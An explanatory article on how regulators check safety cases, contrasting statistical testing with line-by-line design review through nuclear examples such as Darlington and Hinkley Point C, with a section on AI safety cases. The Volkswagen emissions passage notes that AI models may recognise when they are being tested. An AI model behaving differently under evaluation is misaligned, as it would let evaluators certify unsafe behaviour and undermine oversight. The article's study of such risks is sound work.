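# How regulators verify safety cases: testing versus detailed design review

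## What a safety case is and the two ways of checking it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer (whoever builds or operates the system) writes it, usually before a decision that would be hard to undo, such as starting up a reactor. The method first appeared formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Railways, defence, carmakers, hospitals and, more recently, AI companies have since adopted it.

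A regulator who receives a safety case has to decide whether to believe it. The regulator can look at how the system behaved when run, or examine the design to work out what the system must do. Checking tends to be the hard part. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), written for a British study group, reports that the computer-based safety systems of Canadian, French and British nuclear plants had mostly performed well in service, but that the great difficulty had been demonstrating early on that they would.

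### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft of a new handbook for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the safety case as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. The consultation on the draft ran until 18 September 2026, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

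For example, a reactor may have a shutdown system whose only function is to drop neutron-absorbing rods into the core when temperature or pressure leaves its safe range. The claim is that the system will fail to act less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, which engineers call a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. The evidence might include test logs, calculations of how fast the rods fall, failure records for the relays and an analysis of the program code. In the argument, the developer connects this evidence to the claim by explaining why the tests resemble real emergencies, why failure records from other plants apply to relays in this one, and why all the evidence together supports 1 in 10,000 and not, say, 1 in 500. Without the argument, the regulator has to guess what the developer thinks the evidence proves.

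Figures of this size are realistic. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British power reactor, required a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 from the computer-based protection system and 1 in 10,000 from its hard-wired backup.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a further component, scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. For the shutdown system, the scope would be a particular reactor, maintenance schedule and software version. If any of these changes, the argument may no longer hold. Littlewood and colleagues describe a change to the software in American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but contained a fault that took down long-distance service on the eastern seaboard for several hours. They conclude that the only safe course is often to treat a changed program as a new one and start the evaluation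 again.

A safety case differs from a file of compliance documents in two further ways. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. The final claim must also be about the outcome. Buhl and colleagues' definition therefore excludes final claims such as "the design follows the standard" and "we tested it with the best methods available", because both can be true of a dangerous system.

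A careful developer also builds the case on several separate lines of argument, called legs in British practice, each with its own evidence. For the shutdown system, one leg might rely on test results and another on analysis of the design, so that a mistake in one does not necessarily invalidate the whole case.

### Who makes the case and who judges it

Kurt Asmis ran the division of the Canadian nuclear regulator that decided whether to accept safety-critical software. "A regulator is not a design authority", he writes in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, and it is not an operator either. The licensee, as nuclear law calls the operator, is responsible for safe design and operation, much as a pilot, rather than the transport ministry, is responsible for the safety of a flight. The regulator asks for evidence that all is well, then grants or withholds the licence.

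The regulator largely decides how much evidence is enough. In a mature field, checking is fairly routine because inspectors can compare a component with an agreed standard. Where no such standard exists, Asmis says, the regulator may have to be much more active in specifying what it wants to see. Canada's regulator was in that position with the shutdown software of the Darlington reactors in the years up to 1990.

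Under ONR's draft principles, too, the licensee cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, also describes the operator as the main user of the document, since its staff need to know which limits and procedures keep the plant safe. Practice has moved away from this, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced the guide as part of an effort to return to documents that operators use, rather than ones they write mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise, confirming what everybody had already decided.

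An independent reviewer often checks the developer's safety case before the decision-maker rules on it, though a regulator may do both. The reviewer can catch problems that the developer was too close to the work to see, or had reasons not to look for. But Littlewood and colleagues caution that the reviewer mostly sees the same evidence as the developer, so a favourable review is not a separate line of argument for safety.

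Countries differ in what they ask the developer to show. British nuclear regulation mostly sets goals. The law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and according to ONR's inspection guidance, most site licence conditions leave the specifics to the operator. Much of US practice instead prescribes design requirements, and the regulator checks the design against them.

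Safety cases spread partly because accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that prescriptive rules led developers to think through the dangers of their own systems. Reviewing is harder under a goal-setting regime, because the reviewer must judge an argument rather than check compliance with a rule. Critics hold that safety cases give false comfort because they are so hard to write and review well. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

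### From watching a test to reading every line

Test evidence comes from running all or part of the system and observing what it does. Design review means examining the system's requirements, drawings, calculations and code to see whether it must behave as the developer claims. For software, much of design review is static analysis, which means examining code without running it, using human reviewers, tools or mathematical proof.

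In practice these are the ends of a range. For the shutdown system it might run as follows.

| What the regulator does | What it sees | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses tests | Plant staff feed in a false high-pressure signal and the rods drop in time | All the conditions that nobody tried that day |
| Reads test reports | Results of many more trials than an inspector could attend | The untried conditions, and the developer's running and recording of the trials |
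| Audits the process | Who wrote the requirements, who checked the code, what happened to each fault they found | That a sound process gave a sound product this time |
| Checks a sample of the design | A few functions, followed from requirement to code to test | The rest of the design |
| Checks all of the design | Every requirement, calculation and line of code | That the requirements themselves describe the real plant |

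The order is rough, and regulators combine methods from different rows. Asmis lists documents as the primary evidence, then witnessed tests, then the knowledge that other regulators have accepted the same product. Darlington is at the far end because inspectors there compared the entire program text of both shutdown systems with the requirements.

For programmable safety systems, ONR's draft calls for independent assessment of both the production process and the resulting design, with the extent of assessment depending on how much reliability the developer claims. ONR's inspectors work by sampling, and should focus on cases where the hazard is high, the design is new, the uncertainty is large or the operator's record raises concern. Asmis gives a similar list for his own profession, and openly includes whether a failure would make the public lose confidence in the regulator.

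Process audit doesn't fit neatly under either testing or design review, because auditors don't run the system and read little of its design. The link from a good process to a reliable product is also indirect. Many standards demand more rigorous development for more critical software, which is a reasonable way to direct effort. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody can, in general, predict how much reliability a developer loses by relaxing those demands.

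### Random failures and design flaws

Failures such as stuck relays and drifting sensors affect one part at a time, more or less at random. The standard protection is redundancy, using several identical channels, any one of which can shut the reactor down. If each channel fails independently on 1 demand in 100, two channels will both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, and four will all fail on 1 in 100 million.

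A design flaw is a fault present in every copy from the start, which appears whenever the triggering conditions occur. The "millennium bug" was one. Programmers had stored the year as two digits, so every copy of an affected program was liable to mistake 2000 for 1900 at the same moment. Now put the same flawed program in all four channels of the shutdown system. When the triggering conditions arise, the four fail together. If each of *n* channels fails at random with probability *p*, and the conditions for the shared flaw turn up with probability *q*, then the chance that the whole system fails on a demand is roughly

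P(failure on demand) ≈ *q* + *p*ⁿ

Adding channels reduces only the second term. With *p* at 1 in 100 and *q* at 1 in 1,000, going from two channels to four lowers the total from 0.0011 to 0.00100001. More channels cannot bring it below 0.001, so the design cannot meet the claim of 1 in 10,000 until somebody finds the flaw or adds a different kind of system.

ONR also says in its draft that shared causes of failure limit a system's reliability, however many redundant channels it has. For this reason, British nuclear practice has capped the reliability claimed for identical redundant channels at 1 failure in 100,000 demands. The reliability claimed for Sizewell B, where four channels ran identical software, was much lower than the cap allowed.

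The usual remedy is diversity, which means backing up one design with a different one. Asmis reports that teams of programmers working independently still make correlated errors, which limits the benefit. Littlewood and colleagues consider it a defensible rule of thumb that a second, different program brings little more than a tenfold improvement. A hard-wired backup is therefore appealing if it is simple enough for engineers to be confident that they have excluded some kinds of flaw altogether.

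Design flaws cause accidents in physical equipment as well as in software. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study in which design faults accounted for 23% of accidents involving industrial pipework and vessels. Software does not wear out, so every program failure results from a design flaw. They advise assessors to assume that any program of reasonable size contains such flaws.

A probability of failure on demand makes sense for software as much as for relays. A software fault produces the same failure every time its conditions recur, but nobody knows which conditions the plant will meet next, or which untried conditions would trigger a flaw.

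### Three measures for comparing checks

A check can be judged by the assurance it provides, meaning how much its result should raise a sceptic's confidence in the claim, and by its ability to find design flaws. A check can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. A long run of passed tests may justify confidence that failures are rare without revealing a flaw in the design. A reviewer may quickly find a serious flaw but be no closer to estimating the failure rate of the whole system.

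The remaining measure is cost and delay, including the hours the regulator and developer spend and the time the system stands idle. Cost also matters legally in a British safety case. Even when the risk is below the maximum allowed, the operator must keep making improvements until their cost is out of proportion to the safety they add.

### The arrival of safety cases in AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases for their most advanced systems and that evaluators, who might be regulators, assess them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their frameworks for managing risk from their own models.

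In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues' study group advised against using neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, in high-integrity systems because the networks can behave unpredictably and their outputs can be hard to validate.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to the form of AI safety cases. Most are written after the model exists and justify its release on the grounds that tests found no serious enough problem. The group replies that in aerospace, a system is safe to put into service because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not crashing in tests is only one step in the argument. They acknowledge that some AI work, including Buhl and colleagues' paper, briefly discusses the earlier stages of development.

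## What a run of passed tests proves

Before a reactor first runs, the operator pressurises its containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radioactive steam if a pipe bursts. The Canadian regulator required a test at 1.15 times the design load, according to Asmis. If the building holds, engineers trust it at every lower pressure and at somewhat higher ones. One test is enough for this because concrete and steel respond smoothly to load.

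A program can handle two almost identical inputs correctly and fail on a third that lies between them, so a passed test is evidence about the input tested and not much else. Asmis calls software testing "purely anecdotal".

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes a strain alarm that EDF, the French utility, tested for its British nuclear business. The alarm should sound when strain changes by more than 60 units over 7 seconds. EDF's engineers tested it with more than 3,000 randomly varied ramps, each about a minute long, and it failed to sound on certain ramps just past the threshold. An undocumented feature had rounded the 7 seconds down to 5. If the device then required the same 60-unit change within 5 seconds, it would correctly stay silent at a steady rise of 8 units a second and correctly sound at 13. But it would miss rises between about 8.6 and 12, so a tester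 who tried only 8 and 13 would have passed it.

A tester who cannot infer from one tested input how the system will handle another can use statistical testing instead. The tester draws inputs at random from the conditions the system will meet in service and uses the results to estimate how often it will fail. This works even if the program's behaviour changes abruptly between similar inputs, because the method makes no claim about any particular untested input. The results can support a claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, for example, but they do not show which inputs cause those failures.

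### How many tests a claim needs

A protection system that fails on a fraction *p* of demands passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails on 1 demand in 100 has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so a clean run of 100 is only weak evidence that a system fails less often than that. The same system has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 tests.

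A regulator who wants confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p* needs enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would slip through with probability no greater than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms, and turning the inequality round because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives the number of failure-free tests:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 99% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000, *n* is about 46,000. When *p* is small, the formula is close to 3/*p* for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles the number of tests, while showing a limit ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

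The formula assumes that no test fails. If one does and the engineers change nothing, 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 66,000 tests in total, with no other failure. The tester has to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because a developer who keeps testing until the results are good enough can get a bad system to pass.

The 99% means that a system right at the limit would fail at least once in 99 out of 100 such test campaigns. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which depends partly on how likely the system was to be good before testing.

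### From Dungeness B to Hinkley Point C

EDF used statistical testing when it replaced the ageing data processing system at Dungeness B, a nuclear station in Kent. Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, report 395 tests without a failure, in support of the claim that the higher-integrity parts of the new software fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100. Software that failed on exactly 1 demand in 100 would pass all 395 tests with probability 0.99³⁹⁵, or 1.9%, which matches the paper's figure of at least 98% confidence.

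ONR and the companies behind the EPR, the reactor type under construction at Hinkley Point in Somerset, disagreed about the number of tests. EDF and AREVA, the French reactor builder, had submitted the design to ONR for assessment ahead of any particular site. They proposed running 5,000 statistical tests of its computer-based protection system on the real equipment, and possibly 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. In *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, ONR repeated that it expected 50,000 and asked the companies to analyse how many were reasonably practicable.

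The companies claimed that the protection system would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. A system exactly at that limit would pass all 5,000 tests in the first proposal 61% of the time, so a clean run would give only 39% confidence in the claim. The same run would give 99.3% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the proposal suited a claim ten times weaker than the companies'. A clean run of 50,000 tests would give 99.3% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 limit.

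Running 50,000 tests takes 35 days of continuous operation if each test lasts one minute, and most of a year if each lasts ten. EDF and AREVA's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011) proposed estimating the length of a typical test, including the wait for the system to settle afterwards. The companies would then weigh the "cost, time and trouble" of increasing the number of tests from 5,000 to 50,000.

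EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report that precedes construction, eventually adopted the regulator's figure of 50,000 tests on the final software release, to give 99% confidence that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. For a second, less critical automation system, with a claim of one failure in 100 demands, the companies proposed 500 tests, again five times the number of demands in the claim. They excluded the operators' display terminal because they considered statistical testing not reasonably practical for a screen in continuous use.

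In *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (March 2013), ONR accepted the companies' submissions as sufficient to close its open issues and left the unfinished work to the reactor's future operator. According to a list of findings that ONR released in answer to a freedom of information request, the operator must carry out 50,000 tests, 48,000 of them statistical, by a deadline tied to the stage at which the reactor raises power. The other 2,000 are presumably functional tests, which engineers aim at particular functions or concerns. Kuball notes that tests chosen this way give no numerical confidence, so only the 48,000 count towards the formula.

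| System | Claimed limit | Tests | Confidence if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeness B data processing | 1 in 100 | 395 | 98.1% |
| EPR automation system | 1 in 100 | 500 | 99.3% |
| EPR protection system, first proposal | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 39.3% |
| EPR protection system, statistical tests agreed | 1 in 10,000 | 48,000 | 99.2% |
| EPR protection system, if all 50,000 were statistical | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 99.3% |

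Only the Dungeness B row describes a finished campaign. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports that EDF's 2017 plan for Hinkley Point C repeated the promise of 50,000 tests. In March 2024 an inspector visited the test bay in Erlangen, Germany, where the supplier Framatome was running functional tests on the software version intended for the site. ONR (2024) found the arrangements appropriate, and the inspector planned to review the test records later. The published summary covers only functional testing. No results from the 48,000 statistical tests appear to be public, and the reactor has not yet started up, so for now the 99.2% is a forecast of what a clean run would show.

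### The ceiling on what testing can show

Aviation authorities want a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of tests. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the system runs for *t* hours without failing with probability e^(−λ*t*), and 95% confidence requires

*t* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

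With λ at one in a billion, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of failure-free running.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the obvious ways around this and rejected them all. Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but 10,000 copies would still need 34 years, and testing must start again if anyone changes the program. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, also need far too much testing to support a claim at this level.

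The remaining way to avoid so much testing is diversity, which means using separately written programs. Two programs that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 would fail together on only 1 in 100 million if their failures were independent. But if 1 in every 100 failures of the first program coincides with a failure of the second, the pair fails on 1 demand in a million, a hundred times more often. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment can establish independence at these levels. Showing by testing that joint failures are rarer than 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million tests of the pair without a failure, as many as a single program would need for the same claim.

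In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion by asking what a run without failures predicts about the future. An observer who starts with almost no information about the failure rate, and then sees *t* hours without failure, should put the chance of surviving another *s* hours at

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of lasting another year. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is about 1 in 1,000, which no airline would accept. These figures assume that the observer starts out knowing nothing about the system. Somebody who knows a lot about the design could reasonably expect better, but the extra confidence would come from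 that knowledge and not from the running hours.

Simulation may somewhat raise the level of reliability that testing can demonstrate. In a submission to a national assessment of universities, the University of Bristol describes its own model, from 2015 to 2017, for estimating software's reliability by running it on simulated hardware. Because a simulator is easy to copy, thousands of tests could run in parallel, and the university suggests this could overcome the limits described in the literature. The tester would still have to show that the simulated hardware behaves like the real hardware and that the simulated accidents resemble real ones, to an accuracy that matches the claim. An error in either that affects 1 demand in 100,000 would hardly matter to a claim of 1 failure in 100 demands, but it would invalidate a claim of 1 in a million.

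Nuclear plant designers have mostly dealt with the limit by relying less on any one computer. During ONR's assessment of the EPR, EDF and AREVA reduced the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems and added a safety system with no computer in it.

### What evidence from design and process can add

The most serious objection to these large numbers comes from Bayesian statistics, in which test results update an earlier belief. Regulators usually know something about a system before the tests begin. They may know that the program is short, that a competent team wrote it, and that reviewers checked it against its requirements. If this knowledge already makes a dangerous flaw unlikely, regulators need less evidence from the tests.

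Passing 46,000 tests earns a protection system the same "99% confidence" whichever group of candidates it came from, but the chance that it is good depends on how many of those candidates were good to begin with. Suppose that 99 of 100 candidates fail on exactly 1 demand in 10,000 and one never fails. About one of the 99 bad systems will pass all the tests, along with the good one, so a system that passes has only an even chance of being good. If 50 of the 100 were good instead, all 50 would pass, along with an average of 0.5 bad systems, so a system that passes would be good about 99 times in 100.

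In general, let π be the belief, before testing, that the system has no flaw that could make it fail on demand, and suppose that a flawed system fails with probability *p*. After *n* passes the belief becomes

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a regulator who starts at 50% confidence needs about 46,000 tests to reach 99%, much the same as before. One who starts at 90% needs about 24,000. One who starts at 10% needs about 68,000, so prior evidence can also increase the number of tests needed. These figures are cautious, because a flawed system that fails more often than *p* would be easier to catch.

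So good design evidence could roughly halve the testing for the EPR's claim. The 90% is hard to justify, though, because a reviewer who feels 90% sure may have no record of being right nine times out of ten. The University of Bristol cites a 2020 Chinese study that pairs statistical testing with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities that can turn judgements about development quality into a starting figure. The network makes those judgements explicit so that others can challenge them, but it doesn't by itself make them accurate.

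The form of the prior belief matters as much as its strength. The calculation above starts from a belief that the system has no relevant flaw. Suppose instead that the review supports only a 90% belief that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the failure probability is just below that limit if the belief is right and just above it if the belief is wrong. The system would be almost equally likely to pass 50,000 tests either way, so a clean run barely changes the 90%. For the tests to raise that confidence, the regulator must be able to say something about how far below the limit a good system's failure probability lies.

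The calculation also treats the review and the tests as independent evidence, which they may not be. If the written requirements give the wrong trip pressure, a reviewer will confirm that the code matches them, and the test engineers will probably use the same wrong pressure to decide what counts as a pass. Both checks then miss the same error, and multiplying their results together overstates the confidence they justify. The calculation also overstates confidence when the reviewer relied partly on earlier test results, because it counts those results twice.

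Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in aviation-level reliability would have to come almost entirely from the assessor's prior belief. If that belief is worth a million hours of failure-free running, a further thousand hours of real testing adds a tenth of one per cent to it. Anybody who ends up confident in such a system was confident before the tests began, so the regulator should examine the reasons for that earlier confidence.

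### The conditions behind the formula

Kuball lists three conditions for statistical testing: the tests must follow a model of how the device will be used, no test may influence another, and the testers must detect every failure that occurs. ONR adds a fourth condition, that the tests must be done on the final version of the software. A count of passed tests means little until the developer has argued that each condition is met.

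The model of use is the operational profile, the mix of conditions the system meets in service and how often each occurs. EDF's engineers built one for a set of relays that protect the motors of a reactor's gas circulators, the fans that push coolant gas through the core. The profile covered start-up, normal operation and two kinds of depressurisation, one with the electricity grid available and one without. The engineers gave four protective functions equal weight in each sequence. The equal weights seem to be a judgement rather than a measurement, which is probably unavoidable for such rare faults, but the resulting figure (better than 1 in 100) is only as sound as that judgement.

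If the test profile is wrong, even a long run of tests can miss a serious flaw. For example, if a flaw's trigger occurs in 1 real demand in 1,000 but in only 1 test in a million, a run of 50,000 tests has a 95% chance of missing it. The engineers would then report 99.3% confidence that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, when it actually fails on 1 in 1,000. If the profile omits the trigger entirely, no number of tests would reveal the flaw.

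Tests are not independent if one affects the next or largely repeats it. The EPR's protection system contains digital filters, which carry traces of earlier signals forward, so EDF and AREVA planned to let the system return to a stable state between tests. Resetting the system this way may hide a flaw that builds up over weeks of continuous running. Repetition is harder to spot. If 50,000 tests turn out to be minor variations on 500 accidents, and the system's response depends only on which accident it is, the tester has effectively run 500 tests. Confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 then falls from 99.3% to about 5%.

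A person or, more likely, a program must also decide whether each of the 50,000 responses was right. Engineers call this checker an oracle. If it misses half of all failures at random, 50,000 apparent passes give about 92% confidence instead of 99.3%, which is tolerable. An oracle that always misses the same kind of failure is worse, because no number of further tests will reveal those failures. When EDF replaced an obsolete pressure relief valve controller, its engineers compared the new controller's behaviour with that of a model and the old controller. The tests exposed a configuration problem caused by a lack of information about the new controller's internal control algorithm. An oracle built on the engineers' understanding of that algorithm might well have contained the same mistake.

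The last condition, that the product stays the same, causes problems throughout a project. After the strain alarm failed its tests, EDF's engineers reconfigured it and ran a fresh set, which it passed. This was correct because the earlier passes belonged to a different configuration. Repeating 50,000 tests is a heavy burden, which is why ONR wanted them to start only after the factory acceptance tests, the last validation before the equipment is shipped. In their 2011 plan, EDF and AREVA expected to develop a qualitative argument for running fewer tests on later software versions. That may be reasonable for a small change, but confidence in those versions then depends partly on the argument that the change was small.

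The system that engineers test can also differ from the one they install. At Sizewell B, they had to alter time delays on the test platform to finish the tests in a reasonable time. For the EPR, EDF and AREVA favoured testing one real division of the protection system with the other three simulated. The strain alarm worked in a chain with an annunciator, a second device that displays the alarm, but EDF had no facility for running large numbers of tests on the two together. Its engineers tested each one separately against a stricter target. After 3,000 tests without a failure, they could be 99% confident that one device's probability of failure was below about 1 in 650, so the pair should do much better than the 1 in 100 that EDF needed. This arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the failures of each device and not a mismatch between them.

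### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen deliberately broke two of these conditions with the software in diesel cars it sold. The cars behaved differently under test, and the official test took place on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the West Virginia University team to measure what modern diesels emit in ordinary driving. The team fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the hills. Both Volkswagens met the standard on laboratory rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route,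 and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was generally at or below the limit except on a hilly route.

Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator retested the updated cars and found only a limited improvement. When the US authorities then withheld approval for the 2016 models, the company admitted that it had installed software to detect emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a formal notice of violation in September 2015. According to the notice, the software used the steering wheel position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to work out whether the car was being tested. During a test, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the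 permitted level. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, later recovered the mechanism from the engine computer's code. One part of it compared the distance the car had covered with the distance expected by that point in a standard test, and left the clean mode when the two diverged.

No amount of laboratory testing could have exposed this, because the cars were almost certain to pass the official test even though they were almost certain to exceed the limit on the road. Road measurements of only three cars were enough because they were taken in the conditions of real use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to recognise the test, but the test results would be just as misleading if that ability had arisen by accident, as it may in AI models that recognise when they are being tested.

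In 2016 the European Union began to respond by adding a road test with portable analysers to the approval of new cars and requiring manufacturers to disclose their emission-control strategies to the approval authority. From September 2017 a new model could emit at most 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and from January 2020 at most 1.43 times. Under Regulation 2016/646, manufacturers must describe how the software normally controls emissions and every departure from this, including what triggers each departure and which strategies are likely to be active during the official tests.

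Neither a disclosure rule nor a road test would be enough alone. When Volkswagen applied for its US approvals, the law already required manufacturers to disclose the conditions under which a car reduces its exhaust treatment, and the company left them out. A disclosure rule depends on the developer's honesty unless somebody can check the answers. The road test is a stronger check, but it covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes, driving styles and other conditions, and software could in principle control emissions well within that range and badly outside it. The two measures work better together. If an authority knows the temperature at which a car reduces its exhaust treatment, it can test just above and just below it. If a car emits far more than its declared strategies explain, the authority has a reason to read the code.

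## Reviewing a design line by line

Asmis considers reading a program from top to bottom error-prone and useful mainly for judging the quality of the code. The reader has to remember what every variable holds from one line to the next, and can easily mistake what the program should do for what it does. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, reviewers instead divided the program into small pieces, worked out exactly what each piece did, and compared that with a written statement of what it should do. They still covered every line, but most of the assurance came from the comparison.

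### The impasse at Darlington

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel. Computers trigger both systems. Their software came to about 7,000 lines of Fortran in one system and 13,000 of Pascal in the other, plus 6,000 lines of assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston report these figures in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993). They interviewed the operator, the designer, the regulator's reviewer and the outside experts two years after the station got its licence.

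In 1982 the regulator told the operator, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to computers as long as the systems stayed as simple as earlier ones, but by 1987 it had lost confidence. Kelly, a member of the verification team, writes in *Parnas Tables* that the regulator thought the software worked but was not of high quality and had not been properly engineered, and that it doubted the product, the process and the people. Ontario Hydro and the designer, AECL, had tested the software extensively, with at least one test for every statement in its functional specification. But that specification was a mixture of English and informal program notes that left room for engineering judgement, and many of the design documents did not exist, so reviewers had nothing exact to check the code against.

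The regulator hired David Parnas, a software engineer then at Queen's University in Ontario. He concluded that the documents were too poor to review the software from, and recommended rewriting it so that each module contained one design decision that the other modules did not depend on. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. They said the code had a good history and no known safety problem, and that a rewrite might introduce new faults. The parties settled about 20 other concerns but reached an impasse in 1989.

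Parnas then proposed checking the existing code mathematically. The regulator agreed to stop treating the software as an obstacle if the check showed that the code did what its specification required and nothing else. Extra functions were a worry because the programmers had added self-checking code that Parnas thought meaningless, and which AECL eventually agreed to remove. Kelly says that Ontario Hydro accepted "reluctantly", since the method was unproven and there were no formal requirements documents to start from. According to Craigen and colleagues, each month's delay to the station was costing the company $20 million in interest.

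### Turning code into tables

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) describe the method in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*. Wassyng had worked on the original verification as a contractor, initially hired for six weeks but kept for nearly ten months.

AECL first rewrote the requirements as mathematically exact tables. Its engineers drew on the existing documents and on specialists' knowledge of shutdown systems for this type of reactor. The regulator had sent them a few pages from the software requirements of a US Navy aircraft to use as a model.

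Meanwhile, a team at Ontario Hydro worked from the code. For each subprogram, it derived a function table, which gives the outputs for every possible combination of inputs. This is possible because a piece of program text defines a mathematical function, as Asmis explains. A single line such as *y* = √*x* turns one state of the data into another, provided *x* is not negative. A sequence of lines does the same, provided it finishes running. The analysts replaced each intermediate variable with the expression that produced it, until the table contained only the subprogram's inputs and outputs, along with any values the subprogram had kept from its previous run.

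A separate team then compared the two sets of tables module by module, using linkage tables to match the names in the requirements with the names in the program. Wherever the mathematics differed, the team had to work out whether the difference would change what the system did. Its members had not helped derive the tables from the code, so they had no stake in defending that work.

Finally, the developers presented the results to the regulator at a walkthrough chaired by an independent consultant. The regulator's reviewer, Richard Taylor, spent one to two months learning the notation and eventually wrote many of the proofs himself. When his result differed from Ontario Hydro's, he asked why.

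A function table has to obey two rules, which Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, set out. If the table has conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, no two of them may hold at once, and at least one must always hold:

*cᵢ* ∧ *cⱼ* = false, for every *i* ≠ *j*

*c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ … ∨ *c*ₙ = true

A table that breaks the first rule may give two outputs for the same input, and one that breaks the second gives no output for some inputs.

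### A worked example

Suppose a reactor must shut down, or trip, when pressure reaches 80 bar at half power or less, and when it reaches 100 bar at any higher power. Power is a percentage, and both readings are whole numbers. A programmer writes five lines:

```
limit := 100
if power < 50 then limit := 80
margin := limit - pressure
trip := 0
if margin <= 0 then trip := 1
```

To derive the function table, an analyst first removes *margin*, which is zero or less exactly when pressure is at or above *limit*. The analyst can then remove *limit*, because it is 80 when power is below 50 and 100 otherwise. This leaves only power, pressure and the decision to trip.

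| The code | Pressure below 80 | Pressure 80 to 99 | Pressure 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power below 50 | No trip | Trip | Trip |
| Power 50 or more | No trip | No trip | Trip |

Another engineer has written the requirements in the same form.

| The requirement | Pressure below 80 | Pressure 80 to 99 | Pressure 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 50 or less | No trip | Trip | Trip |
| Power above 50 | No trip | No trip | Trip |

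The six decisions match, but the row headings do not. At exactly 50% power, the program lets the pressure reach 100 bar when it should trip the reactor at 80. If the operators often hold the reactor at half power, it could spend many hours in the one condition where the protection is wrong.

A tester might reasonably try powers of 30 and 70, each with pressures of 60, 90 and 110. These six tests run every line of the program, take both branches of each condition and cover every cell of the requirements table. The program passes all six tests.

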